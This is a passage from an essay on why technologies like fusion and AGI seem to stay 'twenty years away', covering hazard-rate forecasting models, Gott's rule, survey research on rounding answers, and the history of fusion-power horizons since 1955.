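The forecaster with the die knows her odds. Someone forecasting an invention doesn't know the hazard rate, and a long wait is evidence that it is low. Suppose her uncertainty about $\lambda$ has the density $be^{-b\lambda}$, where $b$ is a number of years. Averaging over the possible rates gives

$$S(t)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,b e^{-b\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{b}{b+t}$$

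With $b=20$, the median wait is 20 years. After $s$ years without arrival, the chance of waiting at least another $t$ years is $(b+s)/(b+s+t)$, so the median remaining wait is $b+s$ years. It is 40 years after 20 years without arrival, and 60 years after 40. The median grows because the forecaster has learned that the technology was probably not easy to begin with, even though it has become no harder.

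Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend nearly the same formula for events that have never happened. If $T$ years have passed without one, they put the chance of none in the next $t$ years at $1/(1+t/T)$, so the median further wait equals the time already waited. Their formula modifies Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that an event happens on the next trial after $n$ failures. The result of Laplace's rule depends on what counts as a trial. In their example, a region has gone a decade without an earthquake, and the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the past decade counts as one trial, but 52% if it counts as ten. The new formula gives 50% however finely the time is divided.

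How fast the horizon grows depends on how sure the forecaster was of the starting rate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson, in which each year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The model represents confidence in the starting estimate by a number of "virtual successes". If the starting estimate is 1 in 100 per year, 100 years without AGI cut it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. In continuous time, $v$ virtual successes turn the formula above into $S(t)=\left(\frac{b}{b+t}\right)^v$. If $v=10$ and the median starts at 20 years, 20 years without AGI lengthen it only to about 21. As $v$ grows with the starting estimate held fixed, the model approaches a constant hazard rate, where the forecaster is so sure of the rate that no amount of waiting changes her estimate.

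The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same numbers without mentioning hazard rates. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of that life, and so a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes how Gott applied this to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott also predicted, with 95% intervals, when the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared would close. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their intervals.

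The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. People usually apply it to books and buildings, but it could also apply to the absence of an invention. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers fusion reactors being predicted in 10 years when the research was 10 years old and in 20 years when it was 20, as we would expect from someone following Gott.

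Ord shows that the effect doesn't require the thing to get sturdier with age. Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough, as long as the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is sure the rate is at least, say, 1% a year, her horizon eventually stops growing, because she has already ruled out lower rates. A horizon that keeps growing in proportion to the wait therefore implies that she takes seriously the possibility that the thing is practically out of reach.

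### Objections to forecasting from elapsed time

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's rule holds for a randomly chosen thing whose age you don't know, but can't be used for prediction once you know the age. About half the dogs in a large random sample are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a 14-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 28. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs, six of which were over ten. For each of those six, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott replied, "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by 2008.

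Caves accepts the rule when you can't identify any time scale, but it may mislead badly when you can. The Chicago Cubs had last won baseball's World Series in 1908, so by 2008 the rule implied an even chance that they would go another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 teams had the same chance each season, the probability of a drought that long was 3.5%, and the Cubs did win in 2016. The forecast looked silly to anyone who followed the game because players' careers and the time between changes of ownership are much shorter than 99 years.

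Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, think this treats Gott unfairly, because he meant the rule for people with no other information about how long the thing lasts. They imagine a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two of them, one that has been shooting for 10 minutes and one for years. Most people would be much more surprised to see the second one stop while they watched. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that someone without data should get some. Monton and Kierland answer that this doesn't help when data are hard to get, and that even when they're easy to get, people need something to believe in the meantime.

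Both sides can be right about technology forecasts. Someone who knows only that people have tried and failed for 40 years can do little better than predict 40 more. An expert in the field almost always knows more, such as how long experiments take, how fast funding is growing and which obstacles have been overcome. These facts provide the time scales that Caves asks for.

AI shows how badly the rule can do when there is other evidence. With the clock starting at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, often treated as the beginning of the field, the formula gave a median wait of 70 more years in 2026. To use it, a forecaster would have to ignore everything AI systems had learned to do since 1956. Epoch AI lists neglect of evidence about how close AGI is among the main weaknesses of Davidson's model. The rule can also do badly early in a wait. Laplace's original version, with one trial a year, would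 have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Sevilla and Erdil similarly warn that their own version does poorly when the wait has just begun and there is good reason to expect a long one.

Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013) used the same mathematics more modestly, to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. It compared that stage to a plane taxiing to the runway before takeoff. It proposed modeling the wait for that stage with a Pareto distribution, which has the same kind of long tail as $b/(b+t)$. The distribution seems well suited to this wait, since there are few time scales to work with before anyone knows the route to AGI. This approach also separates two things that a stated horizon usually mixes together, the wait for a route and the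 time needed to follow it.

### When the steps are known

Now suppose the route is known and has four steps left, which have to happen in order and take five years each on average. The mean wait is 20 years and falls by five with each completed step, so the forecaster should say 20, then 15, 10 and 5. If each step has its own constant hazard rate, the medians are a little shorter, at about 18, 13, 8 and 3 years.

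This is the only model here in which the horizon reliably shrinks, though it shrinks when researchers finish steps, not simply because time passes. If they have spent ten years on the first step without finishing it, the horizon is still 20 years. An outsider who can't see which step they are on has to guess from how much time has passed, so her horizon falls more smoothly.

The forecaster also has to know how many steps there are. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew this for AGI, and expected that people still wouldn't know how many more breakthroughs they needed after the next one. A version of the model fits this exactly. Suppose each step takes five years on average, with a constant hazard rate, and has a 1 in 4 chance of being the last one needed. On average four steps remain, so the mean wait is 20 years. After a breakthrough that isn't the last, both averages are the same as before.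 The field can therefore make real progress for decades while an honest forecast stays at 20 years. This also answers part of the complaint about the die, because the forecaster does learn from each breakthrough that it wasn't enough.

### Telling the models apart

A forecast of "20 years" could come from any of these models. In the table below, they all start with a median of about 20 years. One forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event ever happens, so the median conditional on it happening has to be shorter, about 14 years.

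| What the forecaster believes | Chance within 2 years | Median wait after 20 years without arrival | Chance of no arrival after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, constant hazard rate | 7% | 20 years | 13% |
| Unknown hazard rate ($b=20$) | 9% | 40 years | 25% |
| 80% chance that it ever arrives | 7% | about 37 years | 24% |
| Four known steps | 0.1% | 3 to 18 years, depending on the steps left | 0.2% |

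Asking for the chance of arrival within two years separates forecasters who have known steps in mind from the rest. Someone who sees four unfinished steps should put that chance near zero, while the others should say 7 to 9%. Asking the same forecaster again over the years helps tell the others apart, since her horizon should stay level if she assumes a fixed rate and lengthen if she is learning the rate from the wait. But 20 years of answers would hardly distinguish an unknown rate from doubt about whether the thing is possible, because the first would give a horizon of 40 years and the second 37, and people would round both to 40. After 40 years without arrival, the forecaster with an unknown rate says "60 years", while the one who started out 80% sure it was possible no longer has a median, because she now thinks it will probably never arrive.

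The series of stated horizons has to come from one person, or at least from people with the same beliefs. If newcomers replace optimists who leave a field, the average horizon can stay at 20 years even though every individual's horizon is changing. A forecaster who lengthens her horizon may also be reacting to news, such as the failure of a promising method, rather than inferring the rate from how long she has waited.

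There is one thing that no consistent forecaster can do, which is to expect her own forecast to drift in a known direction. If she knows that next year she will on average name a later date than she does today, she should name the later date now. At first sight a horizon that never shrinks breaks this rule, because the arrival date slips by a year every year. The die shows why it doesn't. Before a roll, she expects the 1 to come on the 20th roll from now. There is a 95% chance that the next roll fails and her expected date slips by one roll, and a 5% chance that it succeeds, 19 rolls earlier than she expected:

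$$0.95\times 1-0.05\times 19=0$$

With an unknown hazard rate and $S(t)=b/(b+t)$, the mean wait is infinite, so we have to check the probability of arrival by a fixed date instead. With $b=20$, the forecaster in 2026 gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2046. There is a one-third chance that the thing arrives by 2036, which would raise that probability to 100%, and a two-thirds chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 25%. The weighted average of the two is still 50%.

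Anyone who looks only at technologies that haven't arrived will see every delay and none of the early arrivals, and may conclude that the forecaster was always too optimistic. A fairer test would use everything she called "20 years away", whether or not it has arrived. About half should have arrived within 20 years, and if only a tenth did, she can't use the die to defend her forecasts.

All this describes what a forecaster could honestly say if she had worked it out, but people rarely do. Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and a similar one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 psychology undergraduates and high-school students, and they had great difficulty finding the right answers. Those problems included the starting probability, the number of drawers and the result of every search. A panelist asked when a technology will arrive has none of these numbers and only a few seconds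 to answer.

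## What round answers reveal in research on surveys and judgment

People who have to name a horizon on the spot usually name a round one. Survey researchers call it heaping when answers pile up on a few numbers, such as 10, 20 and 50, and almost nobody gives the numbers next to them. They have mostly studied it in questions about inflation, health and money. Their results matter for technology forecasts because a round horizon seems to be a sign that the speaker doesn't really know.

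Which numbers are round depends on the unit. According to Shape of Code's *Rounding and heaping in non-software estimates* (2022), people who estimate software tasks in hours often choose 7 and 14, because they count seven hours to a working day. Similarly, a technology forecaster in 2026 who thinks in years from now might say "20 years", which means 2046, while one who thinks in calendar dates might say "2050", which is 24 years away. Their beliefs could be identical, but if both keep repeating the same answer, the first will have a fixed horizon, like Ben, and the second a fixed date, like Anna.

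### Does uncertainty make people round?

Economists would like round answers to reveal uncertainty, because uncertainty is hard to measure and old surveys are full of round numbers. Binder (2017), in *Measuring uncertainty based on rounding*, used them to estimate how uncertain American consumers had been about inflation since 1978. The method starts from a linguistic principle, which Binder's 2015 slides give as "Round numbers suggest round interpretations." It assumes that very uncertain people answer in multiples of five and everyone else answers in whole numbers, which are sometimes multiples of five by chance.

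A round answer therefore isn't enough to classify anyone. In the Mercatus Center's *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty Is Rising*, Binder explains that someone who says 10% is probably highly uncertain if very few people that month said 9% or 11%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of respondents say "10" and 3% say each of its neighbours. About 3% would have said "10" without rounding, so roughly four-fifths of the people who said it were rounding. If 10% had given each neighbouring answer, only a third of the people who said "10" would have been rounding. By the same logic, if hardly anyone in a technology survey says 19 or 21 years, nearly everyone who says 20 is rounding.

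Binder's measure rises in bad economic times and when consumers disagree more about inflation. It is lowest among college graduates, men, stock market investors and people with high incomes. These patterns might well reflect uncertainty, but they might also reflect how comfortable people are with percentages. Gideon, Hsu and Helppie-McFall (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found more rounding among respondents with low ability.

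Only an experiment can separate these explanations. Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013), in *Uncertainty causes rounding*, varied people's uncertainty by changing the difficulty of a colour-detection task. The harder task made their beliefs more spread out, and they rounded more. But a harder task also takes more effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether uncertainty or effort made them round more.

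*Rounding Up* (McMahon, Petersen and Rholes, 2026) separated the two in a forecasting task. Working in groups of seven, 293 people made 17,328 forecasts of inflation in simulated economies that each ran for 30 periods. They predicted inflation one and two periods ahead, in hundredths of a percentage point, and earned more for smaller errors. They also gave a range around each forecast, and earned more for a narrower range if inflation fell inside it. The paper counts a forecast as rounded if it is a multiple of ten. About 48% of the one-period-ahead forecasts were rounded, compared with the 10% expected if people had no favourite last digits.

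Some groups faced a more volatile economy than others. Volatility raised the share of rounded forecasts by about 10 percentage points the first time people played, but had little effect the second time, apparently because they had got used to it. A sudden large shock raised rounding by about 5 percentage points, regardless of the players' experience.

The groups also differed in what a simulated central bank told them about future inflation. In the table, the comparison group saw a single predicted number for each period.

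| What the central bank published | Change in reported uncertainty, one period ahead | Change in rounding, one period ahead | Change in rounding, two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.24 standard deviations | +9 points | +13 points |
| A number and a range around it | +0.42 | +5 points (not significant) | +7 points (barely significant) |
| A range only | +0.83 | +15 points | +23 points |

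People who saw a number with a range were more uncertain than people who saw nothing, but they rounded less, so uncertainty can't be the only cause of rounding. People also round when they have no number to start from. McMahon and colleagues attribute 58% to 86% of the rounding that their experiment explains to differences in what people were told, and the rest to volatility. But the experiment explains little of the rounding overall, because the central bank's messages account for less than 3% of the variation in who rounded and when.

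The link is too weak for a listener to learn much from one round answer. In this experiment, someone whose uncertainty was one standard deviation above average rounded about 56% of the time, compared with 48% for someone of average uncertainty. If a listener knows that one of two forecasters is that much more uncertain than the other, but not which, a round number from one of them raises the chance that that forecaster is the more uncertain one from 50% to about 54%.

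People also round less with practice. In the New York Federal Reserve's monthly consumer survey, McMahon and colleagues found that 45% of new respondents gave rounded inflation forecasts, but only about 30% did after ten months of answering the same question. Among first-time respondents, those who rounded gave forecasts almost 7 percentage points higher than those who didn't. An AI researcher who answers one survey about arrival dates is more like the newcomers, even after decades in the field, because she has rarely had to express her view as a number of years.

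### What people say about their own rounding

In *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked people why they round, using a German household survey run by the Bundesbank, the country's central bank. In July 2024, the survey asked people to divide 100% among possible ranges for next year's inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five. The survey then told them that their answers looked rounded and asked for the main reason.

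Of the 2,174 households that answered, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations. Another 24% said they had wanted to simplify, 14% had been uncertain, and about 7% had wanted to save time. The rest mostly said they didn't know what inflation or probability meant, or would rather not have answered.

Dovern and Glas also used the survey to estimate each household's uncertainty from how widely it had spread its probabilities. Households that gave a round figure for inflation itself were much more uncertain than others. Their standard deviations were about 0.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.6 across households. But the 14% who said they had rounded out of uncertainty were no more uncertain than those who gave other reasons.

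Dovern and Glas acknowledge that people may be bad at explaining their own answers. Someone who has just given a round number may also prefer to defend it as what she really thinks. Uncertainty could also lead to rounding indirectly. A person with only a vague idea of next year's inflation loses nothing by simplifying, so "I wanted to simplify" could be a true answer from someone who would have been more exact if she had known more. Dovern (2026) has registered a randomised trial in which some households see past inflation figures or the spread of expert forecasts before they answer again. The trial should show whether changing people's uncertainty changes how they round in an ordinary survey.

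Among professional forecasters, the connection between rounding and uncertainty mostly disappears. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, studied 127 regular participants in a quarterly survey of professionals who forecast the American economy. They rounded their inflation and unemployment figures only a little, but more than half of the probabilities they gave for the economy shrinking in the current quarter were multiples of 10. Clements found little sign in either case that the more uncertain forecasters rounded more, though a version of Binder's two-type model gave the idea some support. Dovern and Glas cite other research in which professionals who rounded were less uncertain. That research suggests they were relying on their own judgment and were overconfident in it.

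Clements similarly argues that a forecast of 2.51% presumably came straight from a statistical model, while 2.5% suggests that somebody used judgment, with or without a model. The safest inference from a horizon of "20 years" may also be that the speaker probably didn't calculate it. That doesn't mean a calculated figure would have been better, since a model can produce "17.3 years" from implausible assumptions.

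The audience also affects rounding. *The Preference for Approximation*, by Solt, Cummins and Palmović, gives the example of someone who looks at a watch showing 3:27 and reports the time as "three thirty". The speaker knows the exact time, and one proposed explanation is that round numbers are easier for the listener. *Video in Survey Interviews* compared answers to the same questions and found that more people gave at least one rounded answer to a live interviewer on video than in a web survey. So a researcher who says "20 years" on a panel might well have typed "18" into a form.

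### How much a round horizon covers

People round more coarsely as the quantity gets larger. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn showed this in 1990 for reports of how many days ago something had happened. People favoured values such as 14, 21, 30 and 60 days, which stood for broader periods. The gaps between these values were wider for older events, and memory is also less precise for older events. As a result, people rounded a wider range of true values down to each favoured number than up to it, and on average reported events as more recent than they were.

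These were memories, and horizons are guesses about the future, but the same arithmetic may apply. Suppose forecasters only ever say 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 years, and choose whichever is closest to their real estimate as a ratio. The boundary between two neighbouring answers $a$ and $b$ is then the point that is the same multiple of $a$ as $b$ is of it:

$$\frac{x}{a}=\frac{b}{x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\sqrt{ab}$$

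The boundary between 10 and 20 is $\sqrt{200}\approx14$, and the boundary between 20 and 50 is $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$.

| Stated horizon | Estimates it covers | Arrival dates, if stated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | up to about 7 years | before 2033 |
| 10 years | 7 to 14 years | 2033 to 2040 |
| 20 years | 14 to 32 years | 2040 to 2058 |
| 50 years | 32 to 71 years | 2058 to 2097 |
| 100 years | more than 71 years | after 2097 |

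Rounding can make two forecasters with estimates of 31 and 33 years appear to disagree strongly, because one says "20" and the other says "50". It can also hide disagreement, since forecasters with estimates of 15 and 31 years both say "20". A survey can therefore show many answers of "20" without much agreement about when the technology will come. The peak in public AI predictions at 16 to 25 years may be partly due to the shortage of popular round numbers between 10 and 50. As with the remembered events, "20" also covers more years above it than below. If the estimates behind it are spread evenly from 14 to 32, their average is about 23.

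Rounding also affects how horizons change over time. Suppose a forecaster always expects a technology to arrive in 2057. In 2026 that date is 31 years away, and she rounds it to "20 years". She gives the same answer every year through 2042, when 15 years remain, then switches to "10 years" in 2043. For 17 years her answers match Ben's, even though the date she expects is getting closer. Someone with a fixed date in mind could say "50 years" for almost 40 years. A repeated horizon is therefore evidence for the pathway reading only if it has lasted longer than rounding could explain. A sudden drop is also weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it seems, because rounding alone can move a forecaster's answer from 20 years to 10 in a single year.

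This all depends on which numbers a forecaster is willing to use. If she also uses 15 and 30, her "20" covers only about 17 to 24 years, and she can repeat it honestly for about seven years. An outsider can estimate which numbers she uses from her other answers. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed doing this for the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey of older adults that asks for the percentage chance of dozens of events, such as living to 75 or losing a job. Their method replaces each answer with an interval based on the person's other answers. If someone only says 0, 50 or 100, her "50" could mean anything from 25 to 75, but if she uses every multiple of ten, it is more likely to mean 45 to 55.

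Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended the method to seven waves of the survey between 2002 and 2014 in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018). People's rounding habits stayed fairly stable from wave to wave. About half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Habits also varied with the topic, so a forecaster's answers about other technologies would be a better guide to her "20 years" than her answers about her pension. If she has said "7 years" for one invention and "18" for another, her "20" probably means close to 20.

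The interval implied by rounding is also much narrower than the forecaster's own uncertainty. The invented forecaster whose curve had a median of 20 years gave an 80% interval of about 6 to 72 years. A listener who hears her rounded answer of "20 years" can still place her median between 14 and 32. If she had said "21 years", the listener would know her median more exactly but would still know nothing about her interval.

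How much accuracy forecasts lose through rounding depends on how coarse the rounding is. Clements found that professional forecasters who rounded their probabilities more were less accurate, but simulations suggested that rounding itself caused little of the inaccuracy. Presumably weaker forecasters round more. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues studied more than 880,000 forecasts of world events. When they replaced numerical probabilities with the few levels that expressions such as "likely" can distinguish, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The two results are compatible, since rounding to multiples of 10 still leaves a forecaster with 11 values. Choosing among five horizons for everything from next year to the next century is closer to the coarse rounding in Friedman's study.

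Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2012 that people assume a smaller margin of error when they hear an estimate in fine units, such as "365 days", than when they hear "one year". This finding may not apply to every phrase with a round number in it. *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* describes how Hesse and Benz tested the prediction that "more than 100" suggests a wider range of values than "more than 93". They asked about things such as petition signatures and concert audiences, where people have few prior expectations, and the prediction failed. So there is little reason to think that listeners can tell from "more than 50 years" how far beyond 50 the speaker has in mind.

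### When "50%" means "I don't know"

People often give the round answer of 50% without estimating a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, looked at surveys that asked for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The answers had an odd spike at 50, which disappeared when people chose from a scale with the options marked on it instead of coming up with a number themselves. Some people had evidently been using "fifty-fifty" as an everyday expression for having no idea.

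Interviews support this. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017), in *Eliciting probabilistic expectations*, quote a teenager thinking aloud about the chance of getting HIV from sex, who said "It could; it could not" and settled on "a fifty-fifty chance". In a Dutch panel, people who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain their answer as "don't know".

A few such answers can badly distort an average. A national survey asked roughly 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16 how likely they were to die by age 20. The mean answer was about 20% and the median about 10%, while the true risk was below 0.1% a year. The spike at 50 accounts for much of the gap between the mean and the median. If 80 out of 100 people say 10%, and the other 20 say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 18%, although nobody thinks the chance is 18%.

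The same teenagers gave almost the same answer, 18%, for dying within the next *year*. Among those who gave different answers to the two questions, a third gave the higher probability for the shorter period, which is impossible if both numbers are real probabilities. But their answers about other events, such as being arrested or finishing school, did correlate with what later happened to them, at between 0.27 and 0.64.

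A survey respondent who says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 may mean "I don't know," but her answer looks like a median forecast of 2050. Asking about several years is an easy check, because if she also says 50% for 2040 and 2070, she almost certainly isn't describing a distribution. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found that people said "50" less often about the percentage of a population that would experience an event than about the risk to one individual, and more often about events they felt less able to control. Both findings suggest that questions about AGI will draw many such answers, since it will arrive once or not at all and few respondents have any influence over when. A surveyor could still ask how many out of 100 technologies at a similar stage would arrive within 20 years.

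People asked for a date might say "20 years" or "50 years" when they don't know, just as some people asked for a probability say "fifty-fifty". Research on 50% answers suggests a simple way to test this. Half of the respondents would answer an open-ended question about the horizon, and the other half would also have the option "I have no basis for a number". If that option reduced answers of 20 and 50 years much more than other answers, it would mean that many of those round answers were not estimates.

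### Imprecision is not the same as having no route

The heaps at 20 and 50 years fit the pathway reading, in which forecasters pick a large round number when they can't see a way to build something. But the heaps would also appear if every forecaster had a route in mind and was merely vague about how long it would take. An engineer planning a long railway tunnel knows every stage of the work and may still say "10 years" because she can't predict the rock, the funding or the lawsuits. A forecaster can also give an exact year without having a route in mind, for example by extending a trend in computing power to the year when it matches the brain's.

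The central bank experiment comes closest to testing how having no route to AGI affects people's answers, since people rounded most when they had no number to start from. Someone with no idea how to build AGI is in a similar position. But people rounded less when they had a published inflation forecast, which they could copy without understanding what drives inflation. If a well-known website publishes a median of 2033 for AGI, researchers may likewise start to give less rounded answers without anyone having learned how to build it.

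A round answer like "20 years" can only suggest how finely a forecaster has thought about the number. She may have rounded coarsely because she sees no route to the outcome, or because she was asked in passing. A listener has to look at her reasons to learn whether she has a route in mind.

### Turning doubt into distance

The pathway reading also depends on people expressing "I doubt this can be done" as "this is a long way off", as well as rounding. This is partly sound reasoning, since such doubt pushes the overall median later. The psychological claim is that people go further than this, and that an unlikely event *feels* more distant in time than a likely one with the same timetable.

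Construal level theory makes this plausible. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed it to explain how people think about things outside their immediate experience. On their account, an event can be distant because it is far in the future, far away, happening to someone else, or unlikely. People think about such events more abstractly than immediate ones, and they associate the different kinds of distance with one another.

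Several experiments treated low probability as a kind of distance. In 2006 Cheryl Wakslak and colleagues found that people who thought an event was unlikely sorted related objects into fewer, broader groups, as people do for events in the far future. In 2007 Alexander Todorov and colleagues reported that when people had only a small chance of receiving something, they cared more about how desirable it was and less about how convenient it was to get, as they do when choosing for the distant future. Wakslak's 2012 work is more directly relevant to time horizons. It reported that people expect unlikely events to happen in distant times and places, and likely events to happen in near ones.

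This literature has a serious problem with publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out failures. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for it in a 2022 analysis of research on the theory and concluded that the published studies substantially overstate both the strength of the evidence and the size of the effects. Their conclusion is a reason not to rely heavily on a handful of experiments, though it doesn't refute the link between probability and time in particular.

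The 2006 and 2007 experiments also measured how people sort objects and what they choose, not when they expect a technology to arrive. A person can think about fusion in abstract terms without adding ten years to her estimate.

A direct test would have to separate the psychological effect from sound reasoning. Researchers could describe an invention to two groups and tell both that it will take 15 to 25 years to build if it is possible. They would tell one group that experts are 90% sure it is possible, and the other that experts are 50% sure. Both groups would then estimate when the invention will arrive, assuming it does. The extra doubt should not change this conditional estimate, because both groups were given the same timetable. If the second group still gave later dates, its members would be letting doubt about whether the invention is possible affect their estimate of when it would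 arrive. If the groups agreed on the conditional date and differed only in their overall medians, the long horizons of doubtful forecasters could be ordinary estimates of timing.

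## Fusion: seventy years of stated horizons

A fusion plant would heat light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), until they join and release energy, then use the heat to make electricity. Scientists have given public horizons for fusion power since 1955, and several explained their numbers. This record is long enough to test the old joke that fusion is "always 30 years away" and to see why the horizon changed when it did.

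### Bhabha, Cockcroft and Rose

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha gave the first famous horizon in August 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He ventured to predict that scientists would find a method for releasing fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades" (quoted in International Atomic Energy Agency, 2008). He called the technological problems formidable, but he knew of no basic reason why controlled fusion should be impossible, and he pointed out that Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than 15 years earlier.

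Time magazine reported that Bhabha expected useful electric power from fusion by 1975, a much stronger prediction than that a method would be found. He may have gone further with reporters than in the speech, since he also insisted that he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, would only call fusion a long-range project.

Bhabha had no method to propose. His remark that nothing showed fusion to be impossible is close to what "25+ years" means in the xkcd table. But his comparison with fission was a rough way to estimate a date, and he seems to have kept to that date. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, someone at a press meeting during the next Geneva conference asked him how much longer fusion would take, and he answered "Twenty minus two". Three years had actually passed, and he may have been joking, but he was counting down,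 as Anna does with 2045. Someone who said "20 years" only to mean "we don't know how" would have had no reason to subtract the time that had passed.

At that second conference, in 1958, other physicists were more careful about what they were predicting. John Cockcroft, who summed up the proceedings, agreed with his British colleague Peter Thonemann that it might take ten years to reach break-even, the point where fusion gives out as much energy as goes in, and at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. Their 20-year horizon was for finding out whether such a station was possible, and they left open that it might not be. Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, expected a longer wait and said that researchers "haven't started to ask the really significant questions". An internal IAEA memo that month described industrial fusion as very far away,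 if any of the existing lines of research succeeded.

David Rose also split his forecast into stages. In February 1968, *Science News* reported that he thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might then need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, which would be 2003 at the latest. The headline, "Power within 30 years", combined the two stages into one round number. Temming reprinted the item in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

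### Five dates for one reactor

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a fusion forecast that stated the funding it assumed. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* covered everything up to a demonstration reactor, which would show utilities what a commercial plant would be like. It separated two technical influences on the date, physics results and engineering results, from three political ones: the need for fusion, the nation's intent and the funding. The planners said that others would decide the political ones, so they drew up five plans, called Logics.

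| Plan | Demonstration reactor | Horizon in 1976 | Cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | possibly never | none | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | 29 years | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 22 years | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 17 years | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | about 1990 | 14 years | 20.1 |

The same people wrote all five rows in the same summer, with the same knowledge of plasma physics. The horizons run from 14 years to possibly never, though they should agree if they depended only on whether the writers could see a route. The writers did have a route on paper. The leading design was the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds the hot gas in place with magnets, and the plan listed four major machines to build in order, ending with the demonstration reactor.

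Plans II to IV cost about the same in total, so a bigger annual budget mostly meant doing the same work sooner. Even within plan III, ERDA put the tokamak reactor in 1995 if a 1979 assessment went well and in 2005 if it went poorly. So anyone who quoted "1998" without the conditions on funding and results left out two sources of uncertainty, each of which could move the date by ten years or more.

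Actual US spending on fusion was between plan II, the plan for 2005, and the plan that might never produce a reactor. For fiscal years 1978 to 1990, plan II called for about $5.8 billion and plan III for almost $9 billion. Consumer prices doubled over that period, so those sums are roughly $11.5 billion and $18 billion in 1990 dollars. By the end of fiscal 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion in 1990 dollars on fusion since the programme began, including everything it spent before 1978. The energy crisis had passed, and by 1985 the government had dropped its goal of a working fusion system by 2000. The country built only the first of the four machines.

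Fusion researchers often cite this history in their own defence, and the 1998 forecast can't be called a failure, because its condition was never met. But that also means the forecast was never tested. The planners assumed that costs would hold and that each machine would work well enough to justify the next, and both assumptions can fail even when a project is well funded. Governments were paying for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, and Temming reported a plan to switch it on in 2025, but that year has passed and it isn't running.

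By 1990, officials estimated that the United States still needed to spend $18 billion, and that a demonstration plant could open in 2020 if budgets rose to about $600 million a year. The 30-year horizon is the remaining cost divided by the annual budget, so half the budget would have made it 60 years. In 1976, the remaining cost under plan III had been about $31 billion in constant dollars. It had thus fallen by around two-fifths by 1990, partly because the new plan relied more on other countries, yet the horizon had grown from 22 years to 30.

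A federal advisory committee was less hopeful the same year. FPAC (1990) aimed for a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, and its plan needed an immediate increase in funding. The target date for a demonstration plant had moved from 1998 to 2025 in 14 years. In 1995 the target was still 2025, though government advisers could already see that the money wasn't coming.

### Forty-five statements

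Plans and famous predictions are a hand-picked sample, and people tend to remember the ones that look silly. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected a larger sample to find out whether the joke was true. They searched three academic databases for texts about fusion containing phrases such as "years away", "how many years" and "always years", and followed up leads from the results. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, including journal articles, reports and magazine pieces. From each they recorded the stated number of years to a first demonstration plant, a first commercial plant, or both. They used the middle of any range and judged from context when a text didn't make clear which kind of plant it meant.

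They then fitted curves to the numbers. Their headline figures are for a demonstration plant, and the arrival dates follow from them.

| Year on the fitted curve | Fitted horizon | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

(The article describes these as the horizons of 30, 20 and 10 years ago and of "now". It came out in 2023, but the numbers match the curve at the years shown.)

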